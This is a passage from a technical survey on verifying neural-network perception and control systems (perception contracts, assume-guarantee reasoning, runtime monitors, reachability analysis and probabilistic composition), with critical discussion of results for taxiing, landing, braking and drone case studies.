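A weakest assumption takes no account of how a particular network behaves, so the network may violate it often. A perception contract starts from the network's actual errors. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the idea in a series of papers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define the contract as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. If o(x, e) is the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x under environmental conditions e, the contract must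 meet two conditions:

- Conformance: o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and every environment in the stated ranges.
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe if the network's estimate is replaced, at every step, by any member of M(x).

Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Choosing M is also somewhat circular, because M has to cover every state the system reaches, and those states depend on the estimates. Li and colleagues handle this by starting from a generous overestimate of the reachable region, much as the taxiing argument started from a region R.

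In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues constructed such sets for a simulated electric car in a 4-metre lane. The car used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they used a linear regression to predict the network's typical estimate for a given true state, including its bias, and centred the permitted set on that prediction. To set the radius, they used the controller and the dynamics. They ran an optimiser to search for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the car's next move break the invariant, and set the radius just short of it. The contract is therefore correct by construction, but one must still measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside the permitted set.

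With 160 cells, the share exceeded 90% in several of them. It was close to zero near the middle of the lane, even though a centred car is in little danger. This was because the invariant required the car's tracking error never to increase, and when that error is already zero, almost any inaccuracy in the estimate will increase it. When the team switched to an invariant that only kept the tracking error below a fixed limit, the low scores in the middle disappeared. Scores remained low for cars near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, which really are unsafe. An engineer who looked only at the original scores might have retrained the network unnecessarily. The team found nearly the same pattern with a robot that drives between rows of maize.

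Astorga and colleagues write the contract as a logical formula. A decision-tree learner proposes a formula that covers the network's estimates on a set of labelled images, and a verification engine checks whether the formula preserves the invariant. If it does not, the engine returns a counterexample and the learner proposes another formula. The formula can allow larger errors in the middle of the lane than near the edge. Comparing estimates with the contract can also reveal problems that do not show up in the car's behaviour, such as an estimate that may be harmless on a dry road but would take the car out of its lane on a wet one.

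#### Automatic landing

Lane keeping involves only a few variables. Li and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft descending towards a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres above the ground. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a standard geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay inside a series of boxes that shrink along the approach. Light intensity and sun angle vary, and the algorithm has to identify the conditions under which the landing is safe.

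It samples states and lighting conditions, fits the centre of M(x) by regression, and then chooses a radius that covers the desired share of the estimates. To keep the measured share within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ, it needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500, and the team used 40,000. A reachability tool then calculates every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates were arbitrary members of M(x). If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, drops some of the lighting conditions and fits M again. It stops when everything fits or when it finds a set of starts from which the aircraft certainly leaves the boxes.

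For one set of starting positions, the algorithm succeeded after 12 refinements, with 92.4% of sampled estimates inside the contract. Most of the conditions it dropped were very dim or very bright. It also dropped some conditions with nearly normal light in which glare from the sun hid the runway, and kept some dim conditions in which the sun made up for the lack of light. These exclusions seem justified, because the aircraft broke the requirement in eight of ten simulations under dropped conditions. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

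*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from staying inside a region to converging on the approach path. It uses a function V that increases with the aircraft's deviation. The contract is correct if, outside a small target region, V decreases at least at a set rate for every permitted estimate the controller could receive. This avoids the problem that circular arguments have with "eventually", because it replaces a condition about the distant future with one that must hold at every moment. The algorithm found contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

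However, the condition guarantees only that V decreases by at least 0.001 per second. V includes half the square of the position error in metres, so an error of 10 metres contributes 50, and V must fall to 6.48 to reach the target region. At the guaranteed rate this would take 12 hours, while the approach lasts about four minutes. The aircraft probably converges much faster, but the condition as stated does not show that it converges before reaching the runway.

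### What testing leaves unproved

The main objection to both methods is that nobody has proved that the network satisfies its contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues say it is infeasible to formally check the assumption against the camera and network. Astorga and colleagues say the same of conformance and propose extensive testing instead. The theorems are valid, but they assume that the network conforms, and the landing network conformed on 92.4% of samples.

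The 92.4% figure is hard to interpret. In 30 further simulations from the successful starting positions, under the retained lighting, 98.6% of estimates satisfied the contract. Each run involved about 1,000 estimates, so an average approach contained about 14 violations. One run left the region that the reachability tool had calculated, which could not have happened if every estimate had satisfied the contract. All 30 runs still met the safety requirement, so the loop evidently tolerates occasional bad estimates, but the contract does not explain why. The evidence for safety on these approaches is therefore largely the 30 simulations, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

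Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of conforming estimates as the probability that the system is safe. The share depends on how the testers chose their states and conditions. A network could conform on 99% of evenly spread samples and fail in the one part of the lane where a particular controller spends much of its time. Li and colleagues (2023) add that their results no longer hold if the distribution of images changes after deployment. In their drone-racing study, where the perception was more sensitive, they lowered the target to 70%. All 20 simulations inside the accepted fog and light conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. So the method located dangerous conditions well, even though the network broke the contract on more than a quarter of samples.

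### Monitoring the assumption in operation

If nobody can prove in advance that the network will satisfy the assumption, the aircraft can use the assumption automaton as a runtime monitor. The automaton tracks the sequence of estimates and raises an alarm before the controller acts on one that the assumption does not allow.

The full assumption refers to the true position, which is unavailable on board unless another sensor measures it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate an assumption over the estimates alone, and prove that leaving actions out of the interface can never make an assumption more permissive. Leaving them out usually makes the assumption stricter. For example, a gust of wind may or may not have pushed the aircraft to the right, with the same series of estimates in both cases. A monitor with access to the true position could allow a right turn if there had been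 no gust. A monitor with access only to the estimates has to forbid every estimate that would be dangerous in either case. For some systems, this rules out every estimate, so no usable monitor exists.

In the TaxiNet model, nothing is lost, because the monitor can work out the aircraft's position by dead reckoning. The starting position is known and each command has exactly one outcome, so the past estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the position. On the coarsest grid, the monitor's seven states correspond to the seven positions that the aircraft can reach. A real aircraft that moved this predictably could taxi without a camera. With wind and slipping tyres, the calculated position would drift from the true one and the guarantee would no longer hold. Adding that uncertainty to the model would restore the guarantee, but the monitor would be stricter and raise more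 alarms.

The monitor already raises many alarms. Păsăreanu and colleagues added measured error rates for two versions of the network and calculated the probability that the monitor had raised an alarm after a given number of steps. As expected, this probability tends to 1 for both versions, more slowly for the more accurate one. If the probability of an alarm within the next k estimates is at least q from any position, the probability of no alarm in m successive runs of k estimates is at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Better training lowers q but is unlikely to make it zero.

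The error rates in the paper's appendix suggest that the first alarm may come soon. For an aircraft on the centreline heading straight, they imply a 29% chance that the estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is then in the state described by the last row of the table above, where 26% of estimates trigger an alarm. Including the smaller risk from a left turn, the chance of an alarm by the second estimate is about 8%.

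The model covers little of what happens after an alarm. The monitor enters an abort state that it cannot leave, and the run ends. The check that the monitored system never leaves the taxiway therefore counts an aborted run as safe, although a real aircraft would still be moving. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, pointing 35 degrees to the right, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It rolls another 6.25 metres, which takes it 3.6 metres sideways. If the alarm came when the aircraft was more than 4.4 metres to the right of the centreline, it stops off the taxiway.

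The response to an alarm therefore needs its own contract, which requires the fallback to keep the aircraft safe from every state in which an alarm can occur, without using the network's estimates. If braking cannot do this, the monitor must raise the alarm earlier, which makes it even stricter. The fallback must also be practical to use often. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for a person to take over, but a landing aircraft has to abort the landing and go around, which Li and colleagues (2023) describe as expensive.

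With such a fallback and a correct model of the motion, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the taxiway in any weather, whatever the network outputs. The network's accuracy affects only how often the aircraft has to stop.

### Acting on a set of possible states

Some systems can respond to doubtful estimates without stopping. A perception contract maps the true state to the permitted estimates, but on board only the estimate is available. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore use an inverse contract, which maps the estimate to a set that probably contains the true state. They train a small network to output this set as an ellipsoid, penalizing it for missing the true state and for being large. Without the size penalty, the ellipsoid could cover the whole room, which would always include the true state but would be useless.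 They tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to shut off its motors inside a 10-centimetre-wide box over a landing pad. On test data, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the ellipsoid, whereas the baseline controller without it failed.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the same idea to correct a car's cruise control and lane keeping, with LaneNet (2018) and YOLOv8 (2023) as the detectors. For each estimate, a learned model produces a set of states the car might be in, and the controller acts as if the riskiest were true. If another car might be 20 or 30 metres ahead, the controller assumes 20.

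The safety proof assumes that the true state is in the set and that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car in front but less reasonable for steering. In the paper's lane-keeping example, risk is the distance from the lane's centre, so a car at the left edge and a car at the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite commands. The method can work only if the set is small enough to exclude one of those two positions.

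The researchers simulated 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only 9 were safe with the real detectors, because five of the six weather settings were deliberately harsh. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe, and the 9 safe cases remained safe. In the 33 recovered cases, it lengthened the journey by an average of 2.8%, so the improvement did not come simply from driving very slowly.

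According to the paper, the 12 remaining cases failed because the true state fell outside the predicted set, which happened 8.8% of the time on separate test data. Nine of the 12 involved the Pure Pursuit steering method and none involved the simplest of the three controllers, although all three used the same detectors and learned sets. The likely reason is that each controller takes the car through different states, so a contract that holds well enough under one controller can fail under another.

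## Cutting a network or a control loop into pieces

A perception contract cuts the taxiing system at the estimate of position and heading, a natural place because engineers understand those quantities. A verifier can also cut where nobody designed an interface, such as between two layers of a network or between consecutive time steps. The proof rules are valid wherever the cut falls, so the system is safe if every piece passes its check. Some pieces of a safe system may still fail, because the assumption at a cut usually leaves out some of the behavior of the component it replaces.

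### What a cut loses

Let x be a number between 0 and 1, let y = x, and let z = x − y. Analyzing the whole calculation shows that z is always 0. Suppose we cut the calculation just before z, and the assumption at the cut is only that x and y each lie in [0, 1]. These ranges are correct, but they allow x = 1 and y = 0, so we can conclude only that z lies in [−1, 1]. The assumption omits the fact that x and y are equal, which is called dependency loss.

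Two methods recover some of what the cut lost. The first adds the missing relation, y − x = 0, to the assumption. The second splits the range of x into, say, ten equal parts and analyses each part separately. Within a part, x and y can differ by at most 0.1, so z lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Splitting takes ten checks instead of one and still does not give the exact answer.

Control loops are full of subtractions like this one, because a controller corrects an error by subtracting something it computed from that error. Suppose x is an aircraft's cross-track error and the controller removes half of it at each step, so that u = x/2 and the next error is x − u. If x starts in [−1, 1], after ten steps it is within about 0.001 of zero. With a cut between the controller and the motion, the analysis has x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], which puts the next error in [−1.5, 1.5]. The bound grows by half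 at every step and reaches ±58 after ten. The aircraft is converging on the centreline the whole time, and only the calculated bound grows. (Loops can amplify real errors too, which is a separate problem.)

A cut between time steps causes a similar loss even if the analysis of each step is exact. For example, suppose a square of possible states rotates by 45 degrees at each step. If the analysis replaces the result of each step with the smallest upright box that contains it, the box becomes √2 times as wide each time. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect.

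The growth can be sudden. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example from Polar, a tool that replaces the controller with a polynomial plus a margin of error. The margin grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

### Cutting between the layers of a network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues did an early assume-guarantee check of this kind on an Audi network that reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a car. They verified only the last few layers. They ran the training images, from one segment of the German A9 motorway, through the network, recorded the range of values that each neuron at the cut took, and assumed that its values would stay within that range. They did not prove that the earlier layers always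 satisfy this assumption, so a monitor in the car has to check the values and warn when one falls outside its range.

They also had to express conditions such as "the road bends right" at the cut, where only neuron values are available, not pixels, so they trained a second, small network to predict from those values whether the condition holds. Under the assumption, they could then prove that the main network never suggests steering far left when the second network detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in that case, and suspected a fault in the main network.

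Ranges for single neurons were often too coarse, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the range of the difference between adjacent neurons, which is y − x in the example. A late cut leaves less of the network to verify, but it also means that fewer conditions can be stated at the cut. For some conditions, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had already discarded information that the output did not need.

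#### CoVeNN

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues prove the assumption at the cut instead of monitoring it. Data flows one way through an ordinary network, so the reasoning isn't circular and the basic two-premise rule is enough. Their tool, CoVeNN, runs on top of an existing verifier.

1. It cuts the network into a chain of subnetworks. It prefers cuts that few values cross and cuts late in the network, and it makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few pieces.
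2. The verifier computes a range for every neuron at the first cut. The ranges are certain to hold but usually loose. They become the input assumption for the next piece, and so on down the chain. If the last piece then satisfies the property, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for the most extreme values that the neurons at each cut reach on sampled inputs. These sampled ranges are probably too narrow to be true for all inputs, so it chooses ranges somewhere between them and the loose ones, for a limited number of neurons.
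4. The verifier tries to prove the chosen ranges. When it cannot, it still reports how far short it fell, and CoVeNN widens the range by that amount. The widened range is then proved.
5. CoVeNN checks the last piece again with the tighter ranges, and repeats from step 3 if necessary, for up to four rounds.

In the paper's small example, the verifier first bounds two neurons at the cut by [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], which is too loose to prove the property. The sampled ranges are [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. CoVeNN tries [−3, 3] and [−5, 5], but the verifier falls short of proving them by 1 and 2, so CoVeNN widens them by those amounts to [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. These ranges hold for the first half of the network and are tight enough to prove the property on the second half.

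Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks, with 20 properties each, all concerning robustness to small changes in the image. Four of the networks are ResNet image classifiers, and three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it. The researchers allowed one hour per problem on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved, with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

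| Network | Parameters | Pieces | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without steps 3–5 | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 10,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 39,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 15,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 113,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 230,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 348,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 706,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
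| Total, out of 140 | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

With αβ-CROWN, another leading verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59. The gain comes mostly from using less memory. In a separate test on ResNets, NeuralSAT alone and CoVeNN proved the same number of properties at three, six and nine blocks. From twelve blocks on, NeuralSAT ran out of memory on every property, while CoVeNN still proved more than half of them.

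CoVeNN with NeuralSAT left 45 problems unsolved. It can return only "proved" or "unknown", so a failure does not show whether the property is false. On 15 of the 20 deep autoencoder problems, it was still refining when the one-hour limit ran out. The number of proofs also depends on how many neurons it tries to tighten in each round. It found 83 proofs with 64 neurons and 95 with 128, but 91 or 92 with 256 because the extra checks used up the time.

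Refinement produced no further proofs for the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks. Dependency loss may be part of the reason, since CoVeNN narrows the range of each neuron but never records relations between neurons, though the paper does not test this. For example, suppose the first half of a network computes y = x, with x in [0, 1], and the second half computes z = x − y. The ranges of x and y are already exact, so no number of refinement rounds would narrow the range of z below [−1, 1], even though z is always 0.

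Stored ranges at a cut are also useful when engineers adjust a network. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) stored such ranges for a network that drives a one-tenth-scale car, retuned the network four times, and found that every new version stayed within them. Each check took less than a tenth of the time of the original proof.

### Cutting between a network and what it controls

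The region R in the taxiing argument is an inductive invariant, so every step that starts in R must end in R. This condition involves both the controller and the motion, and no single tool handles both well when the controller is a neural network. The network is too large for general-purpose logic solvers, and network verifiers generally do not accept the equations of motion.

Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the condition in two with what they call a bridge predicate, a statement B about the state s and the command a:

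1. If s is in R and the network outputs a, then B holds.
2. If B holds and the system moves according to s and a, then the next state is in R.

A network verifier can deal with the first condition and a logic solver with the second.

The bridge has to mention the state as well as the command. The paper shows this with a counter s that runs from 0 to 3. The controller outputs −1 ("add one") when s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 ("reset to zero") when s is 3. The most that a statement about the command alone can say is that it is −1 or 1. That allows the command "add one" when s is 3, which takes the counter to 4. So no bridge about the command alone works, although the system is safe. A bridge that pairs 0, 1 and 2 with −1, and 3 with 1, does work. (A perception contract pairs values in the same way, since the estimates it permits depend on the true state.)

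Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge by splitting the candidate invariant R into pieces. For the aircraft that removes half its error at each step, let R be the interval [−1, 1]. The algorithm first treats R as one piece, where u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and finds that x − u might be as large as 1.5. This bound is too loose to prove that x − u stays in R, so the algorithm splits R at zero. For x in [0, 1], u lies in [0, 0.5], so x − u lies in [−0.5, 1], which is inside R. The same argument covers the other half by symmetry, which completes the proof. The bridge consists of the two pairs of ranges. Its first condition needs no separate check, because the network verifier produced each range of u from the matching range of x. If the algorithm finds a piece from which every move allowed by the ranges leaves R, it reports that R is not an invariant.

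They tested the method on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, using two-layer controllers with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer. The baseline gave the whole condition to Z3, a logic solver. Without random disturbances, Z3 took 52 seconds for the smallest controller and 20 minutes for one with 56 neurons per layer, and exceeded the one-hour limit for every larger one. The split check took at most 3.1 seconds per controller. It proved eight of the nine controllers safe and showed that the region was not invariant for the ninth. With disturbances, it proved all nine safe in at most 5.3 seconds each. The paper says the method reduces verification time from hours to seconds, but the longest baseline run that finished took 50 minutes, and the unfinished runs hit the one-hour limit.

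The baseline was weak. NNV, a tool that calculates where a system can go over a fixed number of steps, analysed 50 steps of the largest maze controller in a few seconds. NNV and a similar tool failed on some other cases because their bounds were too loose, and their results cover only a fixed number of steps, whereas an invariant holds forever. The bigger limitation is that someone has to supply R. The maze also has only two state variables. Each split halves a piece along every dimension, which produces four new pieces in the maze and would produce 1,024 with ten variables.

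### Joining the pieces again

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It starts from the 2021 taxiing study that replaced the camera with an image generator. That study divides the states into small rectangular cells. For each cell, it calculates the range of possible steering commands, combines this with the cell's range of states to get a range of next states, and marks every cell that overlaps this last range as reachable.

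Cai and colleagues identify two errors in this procedure, one for each cut described earlier. The one-step error arises because the range of commands no longer shows which state each command belongs to. They reduce it by analysing the generator, controller and dynamics together as one function from state to next state. The multi-step error arises because each step starts from whole cells, including parts the aircraft cannot reach. They reduce it by chaining two or three copies of this combined function, so that rounding to cells happens less often.

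In the taxiing system, the set of reachable cells eventually settles around the centreline. The final set contains 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the joined method, and 240 with the joined method over two steps.

The difference was larger for a braking car that approaches a stopped vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells of distance and speed, and simulations found failures in 3,463 of them. With one step at a time, the joined method proved none of the others safe, even for a car about 60 metres away moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. This car can move at most 1.5 centimetres in a step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. But a car at the edge of its cell closest to the obstacle then crosses into the next cell, and the analysis marks that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the marked cells extend all the way to the obstacle, although the car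 could have moved at most 1.5 metres. The method proved 384 cells safe with two steps joined and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 undecided.

Cai and colleagues could not practically go beyond three steps, because each additional step adds another copy of all three components. They had more success with a controller that acted 5 times a second instead of 20. It was slightly worse, with simulations finding 4.4% more unsafe cells, but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because there were fewer steps at which to lose information.

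### When to cut and when to join

CoVeNN's gains from cutting are consistent with Cai and colleagues' gains from joining, because the methods they improve on failed for opposite reasons. NeuralSAT ran out of memory, so cutting helped by saving memory, even though it made the analysis looser. The one-step analysis of the braking car finished, but its bounds were too loose to prove anything, so joining steps helped by keeping dependencies. Whether to cut or join therefore depends on whether the analysis runs out of memory or its bounds are too loose.

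The number of cuts also matters, because each cut loses dependencies. CoVeNN cuts a network only once or twice, while the braking analysis lost dependencies at every control step. Zhou and Tripakis also cut within every step, but their losses do not accumulate, because each check starts again from R and not from the inflated result of the previous step. R has to be found first, and the inflation from a single step has to fit within the margin between the states the system actually reaches and the edge of R.

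Several recent tools for control loops combine analysing one step at a time with analysing several steps together. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the key challenge for joint analysis, so the aim is to use it only where it helps. *TTT* (2024) adapts the refinement over time to a given computing budget, and on some examples it was 20–70% faster than earlier hand-tuned schedules for the same error. *Closing the Loop* (2026) analyses one step at a time by default and joins steps only for the times when the safety check fails. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works backwards from a target set, and its hybrid version uses the quick stepwise result to narrow the region that the joint analysis must cover.

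### Cutting an image into objects

A proof that relies on an image generator covers only the images the generator can produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids a learned generator in simulated scenes by bounding the drawing process itself, one object at a time. One test system, Acrobot, is a pair of linked arms. In the image, the first arm rotates with the angle of its joint, and the second rotates with its own joint while also moving with the end of the first. For a given range of angles, an existing tool bounds how each pixel of each arm can change, and the method then blends the arms into one image.

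Blending is another place where a cut can lose a dependency. If α is the share of a pixel that an object covers, then

pixel = α × object + (1 − α) × background.

Suppose a pixel blends an object and a background, weighted by α and 1 − α, and both are the same grey, 0.5. The pixel is then 0.5 whatever α is. But if α can be anything from 0 to 1 and the analysis bounds the two weighted terms separately, each lies in [0, 0.5] and their sum in [0, 1], from black to white. Estornell and colleagues limit this loss of precision by writing the bounds for each object as linear functions of its position and angle instead of plain ranges, so the bounds on the blended image still depend on the state that produced it.

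They tested the method on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one image of that size took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 for Acrobot. The method gave useful bounds on the state for several steps ahead, but they loosened over time, fastest for Acrobot with the largest images. This is probably partly because the algorithm, as written in the paper, passes the dynamics a range of states and a separate range of commands, and starts every step from a new box. They expect that analysing several steps at once would give tighter bounds.

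The method needs a scene made of known objects whose appearance changes with the state in a known way. A simulator can provide this, but for a real taxiway someone would also have to describe the shadows, the glare and every vehicle that might drive into view.

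## Combining probabilities of failure across components

The proof rules in the previous sections require contracts that always hold, but a neural network rarely satisfies its contract every time. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, 7.6% of sampled estimates fell outside the perception contract. To say how safe such a system is, an engineer has to combine the probabilities that its components fail.

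### Adding failures and multiplying successes

Suppose a run of the system is safe whenever two contracts both hold, and that they hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that at least one fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), because this sum counts the runs on which both fail twice. Therefore

P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The union bound adds the components' failure probabilities and holds however the failures are related, but it weakens quickly as components are added. If fifty components each keep their contracts with probability 0.99, the probability that they all do is at least 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. With a hundred components the bound is zero, which is no guarantee. For the bound to reach 0.99 with fifty components, each may fail on average at most once in 5,000 runs.

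Multiplying the probabilities gives a better figure, 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, but it is correct only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that no component fails can be anywhere from 0.5, if no two components ever fail on the same run, to 0.99, if all fifty fail on the same runs.

Components of one machine seldom fail independently, because they share conditions such as light and rain. Suppose it is dark on 10% of a car's runs, and each of its two cameras fails on half of the dark runs and 1% of the bright ones. Within each kind of light, the cameras fail independently. Each camera then fails on 5.9% of all runs. If the car needs only one working camera, multiplying the two failure rates gives a 0.35% chance of losing both. Both cameras actually fail on 2.5% of runs, about seven times as many, and nearly all of those runs are dark.

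If the car needs both cameras, the same common cause makes the result of multiplication slightly too low, at 88.5% instead of the true 90.7%. But if glare blinds one camera and darkness the other, their failures never coincide, so the union bound is exact and multiplication gives too high a figure.

One kind of multiplication is always valid:

P(both hold) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given that the first does).

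To use it, an engineer has to measure the second component on runs where the first has kept its contract. The engineer can instead calculate the probabilities separately for dark and bright runs and average the results, as in the camera example, but this accounts only for common causes that somebody has identified.

### Probabilistic assume-guarantee rules

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, put probabilities into the assume-guarantee triple. Their components make random moves, but they also make choices to which nobody can assign a probability, such as which component acts next. A scheduler is any rule for making those choices, and a guarantee has to hold for every scheduler. The triple

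⟨A⟩≥a M ⟨P⟩≥p

is true if, under every scheduler for which A holds with probability at least a, P holds with probability at least p. The basic rule keeps its shape:

1. ⟨A⟩≥a M₁ ⟨P⟩≥p
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩≥a

Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁‖M₂ ⟨P⟩≥p.

In their example, M₂ is a controller that switches off a device, M₁. The controller should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly if it has received the warning, and fails 10% of the time if it hasn't. The assumption A, which the controller satisfies, is that the warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8. Under A, no scheduler can make the device fail with probability above 0.02, because the worst one omits the warning with probability 0.2, which leads to failure with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The system is therefore safe with probability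 at least 0.98.

Multiplication is valid here because 0.1 is the device's failure rate given that the warning is missing. The union bound is much looser. The contracts "the warning comes first" and "a warned device never fails" hold with probabilities 0.8 and 1, so the bound is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. It counts every missing warning as a system failure, whereas the triple records how the device behaves when its assumption fails.

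A tool can check the triple by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of M₁ combined with the automata for A and P. *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) also covers the expected use of resources such as time or energy, and its case studies include systems too large to check as a whole. Engineers had to write the assumptions by hand until Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker generated them with L* in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*.

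These rules do not remove the problem of common causes. When two components act together, the model multiplies the probabilities of their random moves. Two sensors in the rain therefore fail independently in the model unless the engineer includes the rain as something that affects both.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one calculation

An engineer's evidence about a car or a drone might include a proof about the braking logic, a manufacturer's promise about the radar and thousands of simulated drives. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that combines all three. It treats a proven contract as holding with probability 1 and an assumed contract as holding with whatever probability the engineer gives it. Testing yields a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, along with a confidence, which is how often the procedure would give a correct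 bound if repeated many times.

The tool combines the failure probabilities with the union bound, which holds even if components don't fail independently. It multiplies the confidences, which assumes that the engineers gathered each piece of evidence independently. That assumption hardly matters in practice. For two results at 99.9% confidence, multiplication and the union bound both give 0.998 to three decimal places.

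The tool's new rule, which the paper calls weak merge, is for contracts that are easy to prove under some conditions and hard under others. Let A₁ be the conditions that a proof covers. If the contract holds with probability at least p₁ when A₁ is true, and at least p₂ when it is not, then overall it holds with probability at least

p₁ P(A₁) + p₂ (1 − P(A₁)).

The union bound adds no slack because the two cases never overlap. The tool draws random scenes, counts those that meet A₁ as successes, and uses the whole simulation budget on the rest.

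#### The braking study

In the paper's first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of three sensor readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. If two of the three readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth, so is the median. So for a wide car in clear weather, about 35% of scenes, the guarantees imply that the distance estimate is accurate to 10 centimetres.

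The table gives the lower bounds after 8 hours of simulation. The confidence for the whole system is 99.8%.

| Contract | Without the merge rule | With the merge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate accurate to 10 cm | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Full braking slows the car as specified (assumed) | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| Car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Vin and colleagues say the first column tests the system as a monolith, but the published calculation is also compositional. It tests the accuracy of the distance estimate and subtracts a point for the brakes. A whole-system test would count as failures only the runs in which the car came too close, so many runs with a brief error in the estimate would have passed.

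The improvement is also hard to accept. Without the merge rule, the distance estimate failed on 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. With the rule, it failed on 197 of 5,519 runs, or 3.6%, but 1,876 of those runs were counted as successes without being simulated. Both figures estimate the failure rate of the same contract over the same scenes, so they should roughly agree. At the lower rate, the first test should have found about 128 failures, and chance is very unlikely to explain 220. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken the guarantees that the proof relies on, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. If the guarantees were false in the simulator, the 94.59% bound does not apply to the simulated car. The larger number of runs alone would have raised the bound by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

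#### The drone study

In the second case study, a drone flying along a wall in the wind must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and must keep approaching each surface while it is still far away. This study compares the merge rule with a genuine test of the whole system, and the counts are consistent. Neither method found a failure. If all n runs succeed, the lower bound on the success rate at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The whole-system test had 1,752 runs, which gives 99.61%. With the merge rule, the tool simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes because they met the rated conditions of every component, which gives 99.81%. The proof covered just over half of the scenes, so the bound on the failure rate fell by about half.

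Neither study uses a neural network that reads images. The braking study's "camera" takes the true distance and adds a little Gaussian noise, and the drone's sensors report its true position plus an error. The simulated camera is therefore just as accurate in heavy rain, when the laser may fail. A real camera might fail along with the laser, and then only one of the three readings used to compute the median would be good. The studies show how to combine different kinds of evidence, but they do not test how well the method handles the errors of a real perception network.

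### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

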